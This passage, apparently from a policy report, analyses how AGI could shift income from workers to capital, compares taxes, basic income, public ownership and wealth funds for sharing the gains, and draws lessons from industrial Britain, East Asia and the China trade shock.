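But competition at one stage may only move the profit to another. Suppose rival chips forced Nvidia's gross margin down from 75 percent to 50 percent. A chip that costs $25 to make would sell for $50 instead of $100, and the data center's chip bill in the earlier example would fall from $33 to about $16. If the data center passed on the whole saving but Anthropic did not lower its price, Anthropic's loss of $3 would become a profit of about $13. Money would shift from Nvidia's shareholders to Anthropic's, and Amazon and Google would collect more than a quarter of the new profit through their shares in Anthropic.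 The saving would reach the law firm's clients only if Anthropic, the toolmaker and the law firm also faced competition.

Even then, cheaper AI would hurt some people. With a productivity of 4, replaceable workers earn 25 under competition and 35 under monopoly, after allowing for cheaper goods. Competition adds 6 to total income, so it could leave everyone better off. If a tax then brought replaceable workers back to 50, the builders would keep 75, compared with 57 if the monopoly remained and kept its profit. Without the tax, breaking up the monopoly would leave replaceable workers worse off.

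## Whether governments can collect and share the proceeds

A government that wants to compensate people for lost wages needs tax revenue, and rich countries now rely mainly on taxing work. If AI moves income from workers to owners, that revenue shrinks just as more people need help. Governments could tax spending or capital instead, though owners of capital have more ways to avoid a tax than employees do. They would then have to decide whether to give people the money, spend it on services or buy assets on people's behalf.

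### Why the tax base shrinks with the labor share

Higher taxes on wages raise more money only up to a point, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that such a tax could raise. If *s* is the labor share and *ε* measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay, the limit as a share of output is

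*s* / (1 + *ε* × *s*).

Suppose a 1 percent rise in take-home pay makes people work 0.5 percent more. The formula then gives these limits:

| Labor share | Tax rate that raises the most | Most it could raise, share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 77 percent | 46 percent |
| 45 percent | 82 percent | 37 percent |
| 20 percent | 91 percent | 18 percent |
| 5 percent | 98 percent | 5 percent |

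The last column shows the most that a tax on wages could raise, although no sensible government would set such rates. American taxes come to about 25 percent of GDP, and no tax on wages could raise that much if the labor share fell below about 29 percent.

If output grew tenfold while the labor share fell to 5 percent, the ceiling would equal 49 percent of today's output, slightly more than now. The danger is greatest when the labor share falls about as fast as output grows. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, total pay barely changes, so wage taxes would raise about as much as they would have without AI, but 11.9 percent of the labor force would be out of work.

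### Taxing spending, then capital

Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to change their main tax twice:

| Economy | Main tax | Supporting taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Wages | Consumption and capital |
| Machines do the work, but people still consume most of what they make | Consumption | Capital |
| AI systems also use most of the output | AI capital | None |

A constant consumption tax does not penalize saving. With a 25 percent tax on purchases, $100 buys $80 of goods, whether its owner spends it now or in 20 years. A tax on investment returns takes a larger share the longer the money is saved. If $100 earns 10 percent a year, it grows to $673 in 20 years, but a 20 percent tax on the returns reduces that to $466. The saver loses 31 percent after 20 years and 60 percent after 50, so people have a reason to save less and the economy ends up with fewer machines. A consumption tax also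 reaches existing fortunes when their owners spend them.

The drawback is that the tax collects nothing on income until it is spent. A family that owns $1 million, earns a 30 percent annual return and saves nine-tenths of that income spends $30,000 a year. About $6,000 of that goes to the tax, which is 2 percent of the family's income, whereas a family that spends all its wages pays 20 percent. Dividing the revenue equally would still leave poorer families ahead, but ownership would keep becoming more concentrated, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge.

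Rates would also have to be high. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all American taxes, because people consume about two-thirds of their income. If they consumed only 44 percent of output, as Korinek and Suh's parameters imply for the long run, the rate would have to be 57 percent. More people would then hide sales from the tax office or do things for themselves, such as washing up by hand because the tax had made dishwashers more expensive. Governments might therefore have to tax some goods more heavily than others, which most economists now think isn't worth the trouble.

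Consumption taxes fail if people no longer do most of the consuming. In the last of Korinek and Lockwood's stages, AI systems own the capital and use its output for their own purposes, or a few human owners already have all they want and reinvest the rest. Only a tax on capital can then reach this wealth. Korinek and Lockwood note that a higher rate raises more revenue now but leaves less capital to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 percent.

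Suppose AI capital worth 100 would grow to 120 in a year. A 4 percent tax collects 4.8 and leaves the capital growing by about 15 percent. If people care more about a steady income over time, the best rate in the model is about 11 percent, which collects 13 at first but cuts growth to about 7 percent. The 4 percent tax takes about 14 years to start raising more each year than the 11 percent tax, which is a long time for someone without wages. The model assumes that a human government can still collect taxes from AI systems that own everything.

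Economic rent, the return above what a company needs to justify investing, is easier to tax, at least in theory. If a company would build a data center for a 10 percent return but earns 40 percent, a tax on the other 30 percentage points would not stop it from building. A cash-flow tax is designed to tax only that extra return. Suppose the tax rate is 40 percent and a company invests $100. Deducting the full amount immediately saves the company $40 in tax, so the government in effect pays 40 percent of the cost. If the project returns $110, the government collects $44 and earns the same 10 percent as the company. If it returns $140, the government collects $56, which includes $12 of the $30 in rent.

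For this to work, the government must also pay its share of the losses when a project fails, which is hard in practice. High profits may also be fair compensation for risking bankruptcy. Land is a clearer case because a tax cannot reduce its supply. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can replicate. But natural resources earn too little today for even a very heavy tax on them to replace taxes on wages.

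### Taxes on compute, robots and AI use

Proposals to tax AI itself would tax either the machines or their use. Korinek and Lockwood would first tax only households' use. A token tax, for example, would charge for the text, images or video that AI models generate. If a factory had to pay it on the AI that schedules its deliveries, the factory might keep a more wasteful method. Taxing a household's use of a chatbot wouldn't distort production in this way. Many countries could collect a tax on household use through their value-added taxes, which refund what businesses pay. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly wait to tax compute and robots until AI systems use most of the economy's output, because earlier taxes would discourage useful investment.

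Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They rank the token tax as the least effective of the policies they survey and prefer taxes on capital, including compute. They divide production into instructions, which people or AI can provide, and the physical machines that carry them out. Once AI can provide all the instructions, companies can copy it onto any available hardware. Instructions become plentiful while chips and robots stay scarce, so income moves from the owners of software to the owners of hardware. A 10 percent tax on software income would raise 2 percent of total income if software earned 20 percent of the total, but only 0.1 percent if software's share fell to 1 percent.

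This ranking depends on separating software from hardware, but customers' bills combine the two. More than half of Anthropic's revenue goes to computing, so a percentage tax on the full price of using Claude would also fall on some of the income from hardware. A token tax might therefore last longer than Growiec and colleagues expect.

The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they consider different effects. Growiec and colleagues study how each policy changes inequality and deliberately leave out how people decide what to save. Korinek and Lockwood give great weight to the investment that a capital tax would prevent. The survey by Growiec and colleagues is therefore a better guide to who would gain from a tax than to how much it would slow growth.

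Growiec and colleagues also discuss permits, which the AI Futures Project has proposed. Governments would cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits and pay the revenue to citizens. This would affect incomes much as a capital tax would, but companies would find it harder to avoid because they would have to pay before they built anything. The cap would also slow AI down, so its value depends on how desirable that is. A tax on electricity would be simple to collect, since meters already record how much a data center uses, but it would also fall on heating and cooking unless the government exempted households.

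### Whether the taxed capital would leave

Trammell and Patel's argument that robot factories could move to low-tax countries applies to most taxes on machines. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) likewise expect that a country raising capital taxes would collect less revenue and lose more growth if it acted alone than if other countries raised theirs too.

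One response is to tax companies based on where their customers are, since customers are usually less likely to move than data centers. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Mark Garman to set each company's contribution to a public fund by its sales within the country. If a company made 10 percent of its worldwide sales in France, France could claim 10 percent of the contribution, wherever the company kept its chips. Consumption taxes also depend on where customers are. Taxes based on customers' location would work well for a country with many rich consumers, but a poor country would collect little from a company that used its land and power to serve people elsewhere.

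Governments could also close gaps in existing taxes. Under American law, shareholders pay no tax on gains until they sell their shares, and if they die first, their heirs never pay tax on those gains. In an article that Dynan and colleagues cite, the law professor Zachary Liscow estimates that current taxes still apply to about 60 percent of the economic income of the richest 0.1 percent. He would raise ordinary tax rates and end the exemption for heirs. Neither change would require officials to value private companies every year.

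A wealth tax would reach more of the gains. A proposed California tax would take 5 percent of billionaires' wealth, spread over five years. Economists who support it say Californian billionaires paid an average of 0.2 percent of their wealth a year in state income tax from 2023 to 2025. They expect a permanent version of the wealth tax to raise substantial revenue even after some billionaires move away. The US Constitution may not allow a national wealth tax.

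### Four scenarios for the American budget

Dynan and colleagues estimate what AI would do to federal debt over 30 years if Congress did not change the law. They start from a Congressional Budget Office projection in which debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent. The extra productivity growth in the table is for nonfarm businesses.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Workers who lose jobs | Who gets the extra income | Change in GDP | Debt, share of GDP |
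|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official projection | None | None | Not applicable | None | 175 percent |
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16 percent | 136 percent |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | +16 percent | 126 percent |
| Job losses | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The richest fifth | +16 percent | 126 percent |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | +35 percent | 126 percent |

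Faster growth reduces debt in every scenario, mainly because government spending does not keep pace with the economy, rather than because tax revenue rises. When everyone shares the gains, debt ends up 39 percentage points lower, and spending accounts for 30 of those points. For example, Social Security pensions rise with prices once people retire, so pensioners would fall behind workers. Congress has usually let most kinds of spending grow with GDP over the long run. If it did so again, much of the improvement would disappear.

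Productivity rises twice as much in the last scenario as in the one with unequal gains, but the debt is no lower because capital income is taxed at a lower rate. Dynan and colleagues use an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent for the richest fifth and 15 percent for the new capital income. They assume that half of the new capital income comes from new investment, taxed at about 10 percent, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits, taxed at about 28 percent. This averages 19 percent, which they lower to 15 to allow for evasion. If the new capital income were taxed at 25.9 percent, debt would fall to 81 percent of GDP, below today's level.

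The tax rate on capital could therefore matter as much to the federal budget as a doubling of AI's effect on productivity. But the 15 percent figure is a rough estimate, and even this scenario is mild for AGI. GDP takes 30 years to rise 35 percent above its path, whereas in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario it rises almost as much by 2030. The calculations also leave out some of the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs.

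### What a capital tax could pay for

In both of those scenarios, capital ends up with about 55 percent of income. With output of $90,000 per head, roughly today's American level, a 25 percent tax on that share would raise

0.25 × 0.55 × $90,000 ≈ $12,400

for each person. This is close to a livable income for a family of four, at almost $50,000, though not for someone living alone.

However, the government could not hand out all of this revenue. If it already taxed capital income at 15 percent and spent the money on hospitals and defense, raising the rate to 25 percent would provide only about $5,000 per person to distribute. The tax base is also smaller than capital's 55 percent share of income, because some of that share pays for replacing worn-out machines. If replacement took 15 of the 55 percentage points, a 25 percent tax on the rest would raise only $9,000 per person in total, including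 the money already spent on services, even if no capital left the country.

A universal basic income (UBI) of $15,000 would cost more than $5 trillion a year, according to Dynan and colleagues. That is nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest. If UBI replaced existing benefits, a retiree with an average Social Security pension would lose more than a third of it, while healthy adults without children would gain. A government that kept existing benefits would need new funding for almost the whole $5 trillion.

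A payment fixed in dollars would also shrink relative to incomes in a fast-growing economy. A UBI of $12,000 is 13 percent of an average income of $90,000, but after 20 years of 10 percent annual growth it would be 2 percent of the average income. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying the payment to income from capital, though they expect capital owners to lobby against this.

Universal basic capital (UBC) keeps pace because each person owns part of what is growing. It also makes ownership more equal, whereas UBI leaves ownership of the machines unchanged and shares only some of the income from them. But if people could sell their holdings, the poorest might do so in a bad year, and ownership would concentrate again. Growiec and colleagues conclude that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate these holdings. This rule would protect people from losing their capital but prevent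 them from using it to buy a house.

Trammell and Ho's comparison of control over capital also covers sovereign wealth funds. The table adds public services, which they discuss separately:

| Policy | What people receive | Who controls the capital | How benefits keep up with growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | Cash | Private owners, subject to taxes and laws | Only if the law links them to growth |
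| Universal basic services | Free essentials, perhaps including food and housing | Private owners, subject to taxes and laws | Only if governments keep funding them |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services from the fund's returns | The state, as a shareholder | The fund's returns tend to rise with profits |
| UBC | Shares and their dividends | Citizens, as shareholders | Dividends tend to rise with profits |

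Owning shares directly does not always give people more influence over a company than owning them through a wealth fund. A fund with 20 percent of a company could change how it behaves, while 340 million people with a few shares each might never agree on how to vote.

Trammell and Ho also ask why a government should give people capital when they could buy it with their UBI. They offer three possible reasons. People who grew up expecting to live on wages might save too little. Each person's savings also help protect everyone else from a few owners with too much power, but people would probably ignore that benefit when deciding what to buy. And a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. None of these reasons is decisive, but the last is fairly strong, since much of the gain in Anthropic's value went to investors who bought in before its shares began trading.

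Services are most useful where more cash would mainly raise prices. If a city has too few homes, giving every tenant $500 a month may benefit landlords, while building homes would increase the supply. Cash works better for food, because shops can easily order more and people can choose what they want.

Many people may want jobs as well as money. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67 percent thought it would be mostly bad if robots did almost all jobs. Asked how people should then get an income, 39 percent preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31 percent a universal payment. Caring for old people might be a suitable public job, because it often needs little equipment and many families cannot afford enough of it. Korinek and Lockwood cite research that supports tying payments to work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such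 as social contact or a stable society. Otherwise, people would be better off with the same money and the freedom to decline the job.

### Google DeepMind's case for a negative income tax

In the Google DeepMind paper *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas compare 24 policies on work, welfare and taxation across scenarios ranging from mild disruption of the job market to an economy without human work. They use several software agents to evaluate the policies automatically, and they look for a "least regret" strategy, one that would not turn out very badly in any scenario. Retraining, for example, is useful if jobs change but not if they vanish, while a large universal basic income would be an expensive response to a small rise in unemployment.

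They favor starting with a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy, and adding to it in phases. Suppose the government pays people half the amount by which their income falls short of $30,000. Someone with no income gets $15,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets $10,000, and someone who earns $30,000 gets nothing. If 10 of every 100 adults had no income and everyone else earned more than $30,000, the government would pay out $150,000 per 100 adults. A UBI of $15,000 would cost $1.5 million, though the government would recover much of that by taxing the better-off. If the number of adults with no income rose from 10 to 60, negative income tax payments would rise to $900,000 without any new law.

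Because it responds automatically, the policy is a sensible first step when nobody knows how many jobs AI will replace. It pays people whose wages fall or who stop looking for work, without waiting for high unemployment. But recipients lose 50 cents of support for every extra dollar they earn, so some might work less. The tax office would also need up-to-date information on incomes, since someone who loses a job in March cannot wait until next year's tax return to pay the rent. In an economy without human work, almost everyone who owned little would receive the full amount, so the policy would resemble UBI and need the same large source of revenue.

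The automated evaluation compares many policies across many futures consistently, but it relies on the agents' judgments rather than on observed effects of the policies. The agents could share a bias, such as favoring policies that economists have often written about. In their companion essay, Jacobs and Imas judge policies on welfare and resilience, people's agency and democratic power, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. Someone who cares most about democratic power might reasonably rank ownership above a negative income tax, because the tax leaves people dependent on a government payment.

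### Public ownership and the Sanders bill

The most ambitious American proposal for public ownership is Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill for a 50 percent stake in certain AI companies. Suppose the resulting fund were worth $7 trillion and paid out 4 percent a year. Each of 340 million Americans would receive

0.04 × $7 trillion / 340 million ≈ $820 a year.

A poor family of four would get almost $3,300, which would help but is a small fraction of a wage. To pay everyone $15,000, the fund would need about $128 trillion. Even a $7 trillion fund would require the companies to be worth $14 trillion altogether, more than nine times Anthropic's value at its first share price. Young AI companies also tend to reinvest any profits they make, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its payments. It would then keep its value only if share prices rose by about 4 percent a year.

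The better argument for such a fund is that it insures people against losing their wages to AGI. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares lose value, but most people still have their wages. If AI replaces most work and the fund grows tenfold, it pays each person $8,200. Korinek and Lockwood make this case for public ownership in general, noting that shares would tend to gain value when revenue from wage taxes fell.

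Dynan and colleagues see other advantages in government share ownership. Companies work hard to reduce their taxable profits but want to increase the value of their shares, so a government that owns shares can worry less about avoidance. Selling a national fund might also meet more resistance than cutting a tax rate, which Congress can do with a narrow majority. And people might regard a dividend as income from their own property rather than as welfare.

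Another advantage of a single, unexpected transfer of shares is that it could not discourage investments that companies had already made. But investors would wonder whether Congress might do it again. If they expected to lose half of the next successful company too, they would demand a much higher return before funding it. Korinek and Lockwood consider surprise taxes on existing wealth impractical for this reason, and because people may see them as expropriation. Pension funds that hold the companies' shares would also lose half of them, though pensioners would receive the dividend like everyone else.

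The government would also have to define an AI company. A law that covered Anthropic but not Google would favor Google, while one that covered every firm using AI would cover most large businesses. If the fund owned only AI companies, it would lose heavily if their shares crashed. With half the shares, politicians could influence which products the companies released, or relax safety rules to protect the dividend. Non-voting shares would reduce their influence over products but would not remove the incentive to relax safety rules.

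A fund that bought small stakes in many companies at market prices would avoid most of these problems. But it would need money from taxes or borrowing, and a government that borrows to buy shares is betting that they will earn more than the interest on its debt. Dynan and colleagues suggest beginning with modest purchases. They also mention a law that would start purchases automatically once capital's share of income passed a set level. Because the fund is meant to address a shift of income toward capital, this trigger would respond to the problem more directly than one based on unemployment. But shares would probably be cheaper if the government bought them before investors foresaw that shift.

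### What Alaska, Norway and cash trials show

Norway's oil fund shows how large a fund must be to matter. It is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $360,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of it a year on average, or almost $11,000 per person, and uses the money to pay for public services instead of sending out checks. An American fund of the same size per person would hold about $120 trillion, 17 times the size of the $7 trillion fund. Norway also built its fund from oil revenue over decades, without having to take shares from private owners.

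Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between about $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce the share of Alaskans with jobs, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. When oil revenue collapsed in 2016, the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. A popular payment can last for decades, but politicians still decide its amount unless the law gives people a firmer right to it.

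Trials have tested larger payments. Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied a program that gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. Those receiving $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. In a German trial, about 120 people received €1,200 a month for three years and did not noticeably reduce their working hours. Growiec and colleagues conclude that such studies generally find that the payments have small effects on work and improve well-being and financial security.

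These results are good evidence that a regular payment would not make most people stop working within a few years. But the recipients knew the money would end, so few had reason to give up a career. A permanent income might change what people study, when they retire and how many children they have. Trials with a thousand people also can't show what happens to rents and wages when everyone in a country receives the money. Alaska's dividend reaches a whole state, but it is too small to live on.

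The trials also took place in economies with plenty of jobs. If AGI left too few, governments would have little reason to worry that payments discouraged work. It would matter more whether people could live well without work and whether the payments would continue. Dynan and colleagues cite an experiment in a refugee camp, where there were almost no jobs. Paid work improved people's well-being more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. Refugees have few other ways to spend their days, so people in a rich country might miss work less.

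None of the trials had to raise money from the people who would pay for a national program. Donors or governments supplied it from outside the group under study, just as oil companies supplied much of the money in Norway and Alaska. The trials therefore provide no evidence on how much owners of AI would invest, or where, if they had to fund an income for everyone else.

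## What earlier technological transitions show

Cash trials follow a few thousand people for a few years, while earlier economic transitions changed whole economies over decades. Total income rose during Britain's industrialization, the rise of South Korea and Taiwan, and the American loss of factory jobs to China. Ordinary workers gained late in Britain and early in East Asia, while many American factory workers never recovered what they lost. Government policy explains part of the difference, though economists disagree about how much.

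### How long British workers waited

Allen (2009) estimates in *Engels' pause* that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. He finds no growth in real wages between 1800 and 1830, so someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before average pay began to rise. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

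Some trades did far worse than the average. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795 it took 300 hours, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). The cheap yarn increased demand for weaving, so handloom weavers, who worked at home, prospered. Then factories adopted the power loom. A handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, which was less than factory workers earned. Yet the number of handloom weavers kept growing, to about 240,000, because there was little other work. Weaving factories employed only 11,000 people in 1820.

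Automation helped weavers while it was confined to spinning, but ruined them when it reached weaving. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he had changed his mind, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, there would be "no demand for labor".

### Whether profits grew at workers' expense

The weavers' collapse is well documented, but the national averages are in dispute. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, points out that the 12 percent figure relies on an older price index, and that wages rose by 18 percent with the index Allen himself prefers. Newer data also lower the growth in output. Other historians find much larger gains for workers:

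| Growth in Britain, 1780–1840 | Percent |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46 |
| Output per worker, newer data | 38 |
| Real wages, older price index | 12 |
| Real wages, Allen's price index | 18 |
| Real income of workers paid by the year | 35 |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark's estimate | 46.5 |

Clark's figure depends on his own price index. Allen argues that some of Clark's changes made the index worse, and that even in Clark's wage series, wages stopped rising for a time.

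The 35 percent figure comes from records of yearly rather than daily pay. Historians usually estimate annual income by multiplying a day's wage by an assumed 250 working days. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, instead collected 6,800 payments to English workers hired by the year and added the value of their food and lodging. The resulting incomes stay much closer to national output. But comparing yearly with daily pay suggests that the working year had lengthened to well over 300 days. At the same daily pay, working 310 days instead of 250 raises income by 24 percent but leaves 60 fewer days of rest.

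Crafts also questions whether factory owners took a growing share of what workers produced. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44 percent. Wages rose by 40 percent relative to the prices of what Britain made, but by only 27 percent relative to the prices of what workers bought. Employers were therefore paying workers nearly the same share of output as before, but British exports such as cotton cloth had become much cheaper, so foreign customers got part of the benefit. On these figures, the labor share was 61 percent in 1770, 56 percent in 1800 and 60 percent in 1860. Profits rose from 17 to 31 percent of income, mostly at the expense of landowners.

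Britain is a good precedent for slow gains in living standards and the ruin of a large skilled trade but, if Crafts is right, not for a collapse in the labor share.

### Why British wages caught up

Allen argues that investment eventually caught up with technology. The new inventions needed machines, and the growing cities needed houses and roads. Capital and labor were hard to substitute for each other (the elasticity of substitution was about 0.2), so scarce capital became very profitable. The profit rate rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent. Workers saved almost nothing, but owners reinvested part of their profits, and investment rose from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s.

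When the elasticity is this low, workers gain a lot once capital is plentiful. Suppose workers receive 60 of an economy's total income of 100. By the usual formula, doubling the economy's capital raises total income to 112 and workers' income to 108. Population growth delayed the point at which capital became plentiful, because each new worker also needed tools and a home. When Allen simulates Britain without population growth, wages keep up with output almost from the start.

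Allen concludes that income had to shift toward owners of capital, since only they saved enough to pay for the investment. If he is right, early redistribution would have been self-defeating. But a government could have taxed profits and invested the money itself, much as a sovereign wealth fund would.

Acemoglu and Johnson give more credit to new work and to politics. From about 1850, railways and heavy industry created jobs in repair, design and clerical work. Acemoglu and Johnson regard this direction of technology as a choice. Politics changed too. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. The right to vote later spread, and unions gained the power to negotiate. The timing fits new jobs better than politics as an explanation, because most working men could not vote until the reforms of 1867 and 1884, decades after average wages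 had begun to rise. Political power probably did not start the gains, but it may explain why they lasted and why factories became safer.

Cheaper food also helped wages rise. Britain taxed imported grain until 1846, and imports of American wheat grew sharply after 1870. Allen considers this secondary because his model reproduces the timing of the wage rise without it. However, the model matches his own figures for labor's share of income, which fall to 44 percent in 1860, while Crafts puts the share at 60 percent that year.

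Crafts argues that there were fewer gains to share at first. Steam power added only 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt patented his engine.

### Land, schools and exports in East Asia

South Korea and Taiwan grew rich within a generation. The economist Alwyn Young estimated that income per person in both places grew by almost 7 percent a year between 1966 and 1990, a nearly fivefold increase. The gains were also fairly equal. Taiwan's Gini coefficient was around 0.3 in the 1970s, which is low for any economy, especially one growing so fast.

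Taiwan and South Korea both redistributed land before their economies boomed. Tenants had commonly given landlords about half the harvest. Taiwan capped rents at 37.5 percent of the main crop in 1949, sold public land to farmers, and in 1953 made landlords sell most of the land they rented out, paying them partly in shares of state companies. South Korea limited holdings to about three hectares in 1950 and let tenants buy the excess in installments. Land reform clearly made wealth more equal, but its effect on growth is less certain. Oliver Kim and Jen-Kuan Wang found that Taiwan's sales of public land raised rice yields, while the breakup of private estates did not.

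By about 1960 nearly all children in both places attended primary school, which was unusual for such poor economies. The governments then pushed companies to export. South Korea offered cheap loans to firms that met export targets and could withdraw the loans if firms missed those targets. A company protected from imports can sell bad radios at home for years, but foreign customers will buy from someone else, so firms could not easily use political connections to fake export sales.

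Both governments were authoritarian and suppressed unions until the late 1980s, yet wages rose quickly because factories kept needing more workers. This is evidence that workers can gain without collective bargaining.

Scholars still disagree about whether industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries, caused the growth. Alice Amsden and Robert Wade argued that officials deliberately created industries that markets would not have built. The World Bank's 1993 report *The East Asian Miracle* gave more credit to schooling, stable prices and exports, and found little sign that favoring particular industries had worked. Dani Rodrik replied that exports were at first too small to drive growth, and that the governments' main achievement was to subsidize and coordinate investment. Investment matters so much to the debate because, by Young's figures, TFP grew by only about 2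 percent a year and most of the economic growth came from more machines, workers and schooling.

South Korea's drive to build heavy industry between 1973 and 1979 offers a closer test. Nathan Lane found that the favored industries grew faster than others and kept their lead after the support ended. Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin found that plants in those industries became more productive, but that money and workers went to the wrong plants often enough to cancel the gain for the industries as a whole. The government could therefore decide what the country made, but the evidence that its choices made the country richer is much weaker. The drive also favored large conglomerates, so it does little to explain the equality.

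### The China shock in American factory towns

China's exports to the United States surged after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, then leveled off around 2010. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates that Chinese competition eliminated 1.5 million to 2 million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. That was about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs and small relative to the whole labor market, but it hit towns that specialized in goods such as furniture and textiles.

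The country as a whole gained slightly, partly because goods became cheaper. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that average real income still fell in a substantial share of local areas, even on generous estimates of those savings. For every 100 manufacturing jobs an area lost to the competition, about 86 fewer of its working-age people had any job, and the damage was still visible in 2019. Few people moved to places with more work, although economists had expected them to.

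Areas with few graduates suffered most. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the areas most exposed to Chinese imports. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age people in North Hickory had a manufacturing job and 16 percent had a degree. In Raleigh-Cary, 17 percent had a manufacturing job and 34 percent had a degree.

The 2025 essay follows individual workers as well as places, and shows that the original factory workers did not share in their areas' job recovery. By 2013 new jobs outside manufacturing had replaced the lost ones in exposed areas, and employment then grew faster there than elsewhere. But the new jobs were mostly in shops, restaurants, clinics and schools, and many paid badly. They went largely to young people, women and immigrants. Most of the original factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with smaller raises than they would otherwise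 have had, and others stopped working.

### What adjustment assistance achieved

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program dating from 1962, offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to workers who lost their jobs because of imports. It delivered little money to the towns that needed it. In a 2013 paper, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that when rising imports increased total government payments by $58 per person, only 23 cents of that came from this program. Most of the increase came from Social Security and Medicare, which mainly support people who have left work. Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* reports that the program helped some workers but had a tiny effect on average income in areas exposed to import competition.

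Studies disagree about whether Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for American workers displaced by imports, helped the people it reached. An evaluation for the Labor Department in 2012 found that participants still earned less than similar workers four years after losing their jobs, partly because they had spent time in training. The economist Benjamin Hyman later compared workers whose applications went to stricter officials with those whose applications went to more lenient ones. He found that approval raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, although the yearly advantage had faded by the end. His comparison is more convincing because workers were assigned to officials by chance, whereas people who choose to retrain may differ from those who do not.

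For up to two years, one part of the program paid older workers who took lower-paid jobs half the difference between their old and new wages. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that these workers returned to work sooner and earned more over time, and that the scheme roughly paid for itself. Anthropic's proposed top-ups for people who move to lower-paid jobs follow the same idea.

Trade Adjustment Assistance was worth having, but it reached too few American workers. Workers had to show that they had lost their jobs because of imports, and Congress let the program close to new applicants in 2022. Under a similar program for AI, the cause would be even harder to prove. If a company stops hiring junior accountants, nobody can say which applicants would have got the jobs. A negative income tax avoids this problem because it depends only on how much people earn.

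### What carries over to AGI

British and East Asian wages rose because every new factory needed workers, and AGI would remove that need. Better schools and new kinds of jobs would then do little to raise wages, and the kind of labor shortage that raised Korean pay without strong unions would disappear. If AI leaves a lot of essential work to people, better schools and new kinds of jobs could still raise wages much as they did before.

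The earlier transitions were also slow. At the growth rate Allen estimates, Britain took about 45 years to raise output per worker by 32 percent, roughly what AI adds to American GDP by 2030 in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. Even the China shock was too fast for the people it affected, and towns adjusted mainly as older workers retired and younger ones found different jobs. Five years would be too short for this kind of adjustment, and after full automation there would be no other jobs for younger workers to take.

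Other findings apply whether or not production needs people. National gains did not automatically reach the handloom weavers or the workers of North Hickory, and nothing about AGI makes that more likely. The price of essentials will matter as it did in Britain, where expensive grain held down living standards, though housing and energy may now matter more than bread. Governments can also tie subsidies to results that are hard to fake, as South Korea did. They would need to choose those results carefully, since a fully automated factory could meet any export target without paying wages.

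Land reform may be the most useful precedent. Suppose a tenant harvests 100 sacks of rice and gives the landlord 50. If land reform makes the tenant the owner, the family keeps all 100. If a robot later does the farming, the family loses the value of its labor but keeps the landlord's old share, minus the cost of the robot. Giving people assets before a boom can protect them even if the boom makes their work worthless.

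The political conditions would be harder to repeat. Taiwan's rulers had just arrived from mainland China and owed little to local landlords, and both governments feared a communist revolt among poor farmers. The contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea suggests that rulers share wealth more readily when they feel threatened. The owners of AI companies also have far better political connections than Taiwanese landlords had in 1953.

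## Whether a national lead in AGI pays

South Korea and Taiwan grew rich mostly by using technology invented in other countries. But many people who advise governments on AGI think the first country to build it will gain most of the wealth and perhaps military supremacy. If they are right, a government that slows its AI companies for the sake of safety or jobs may be giving up its people's future prosperity. Racing is much harder to justify if followers can catch up within a year or two.

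### The case for getting there first

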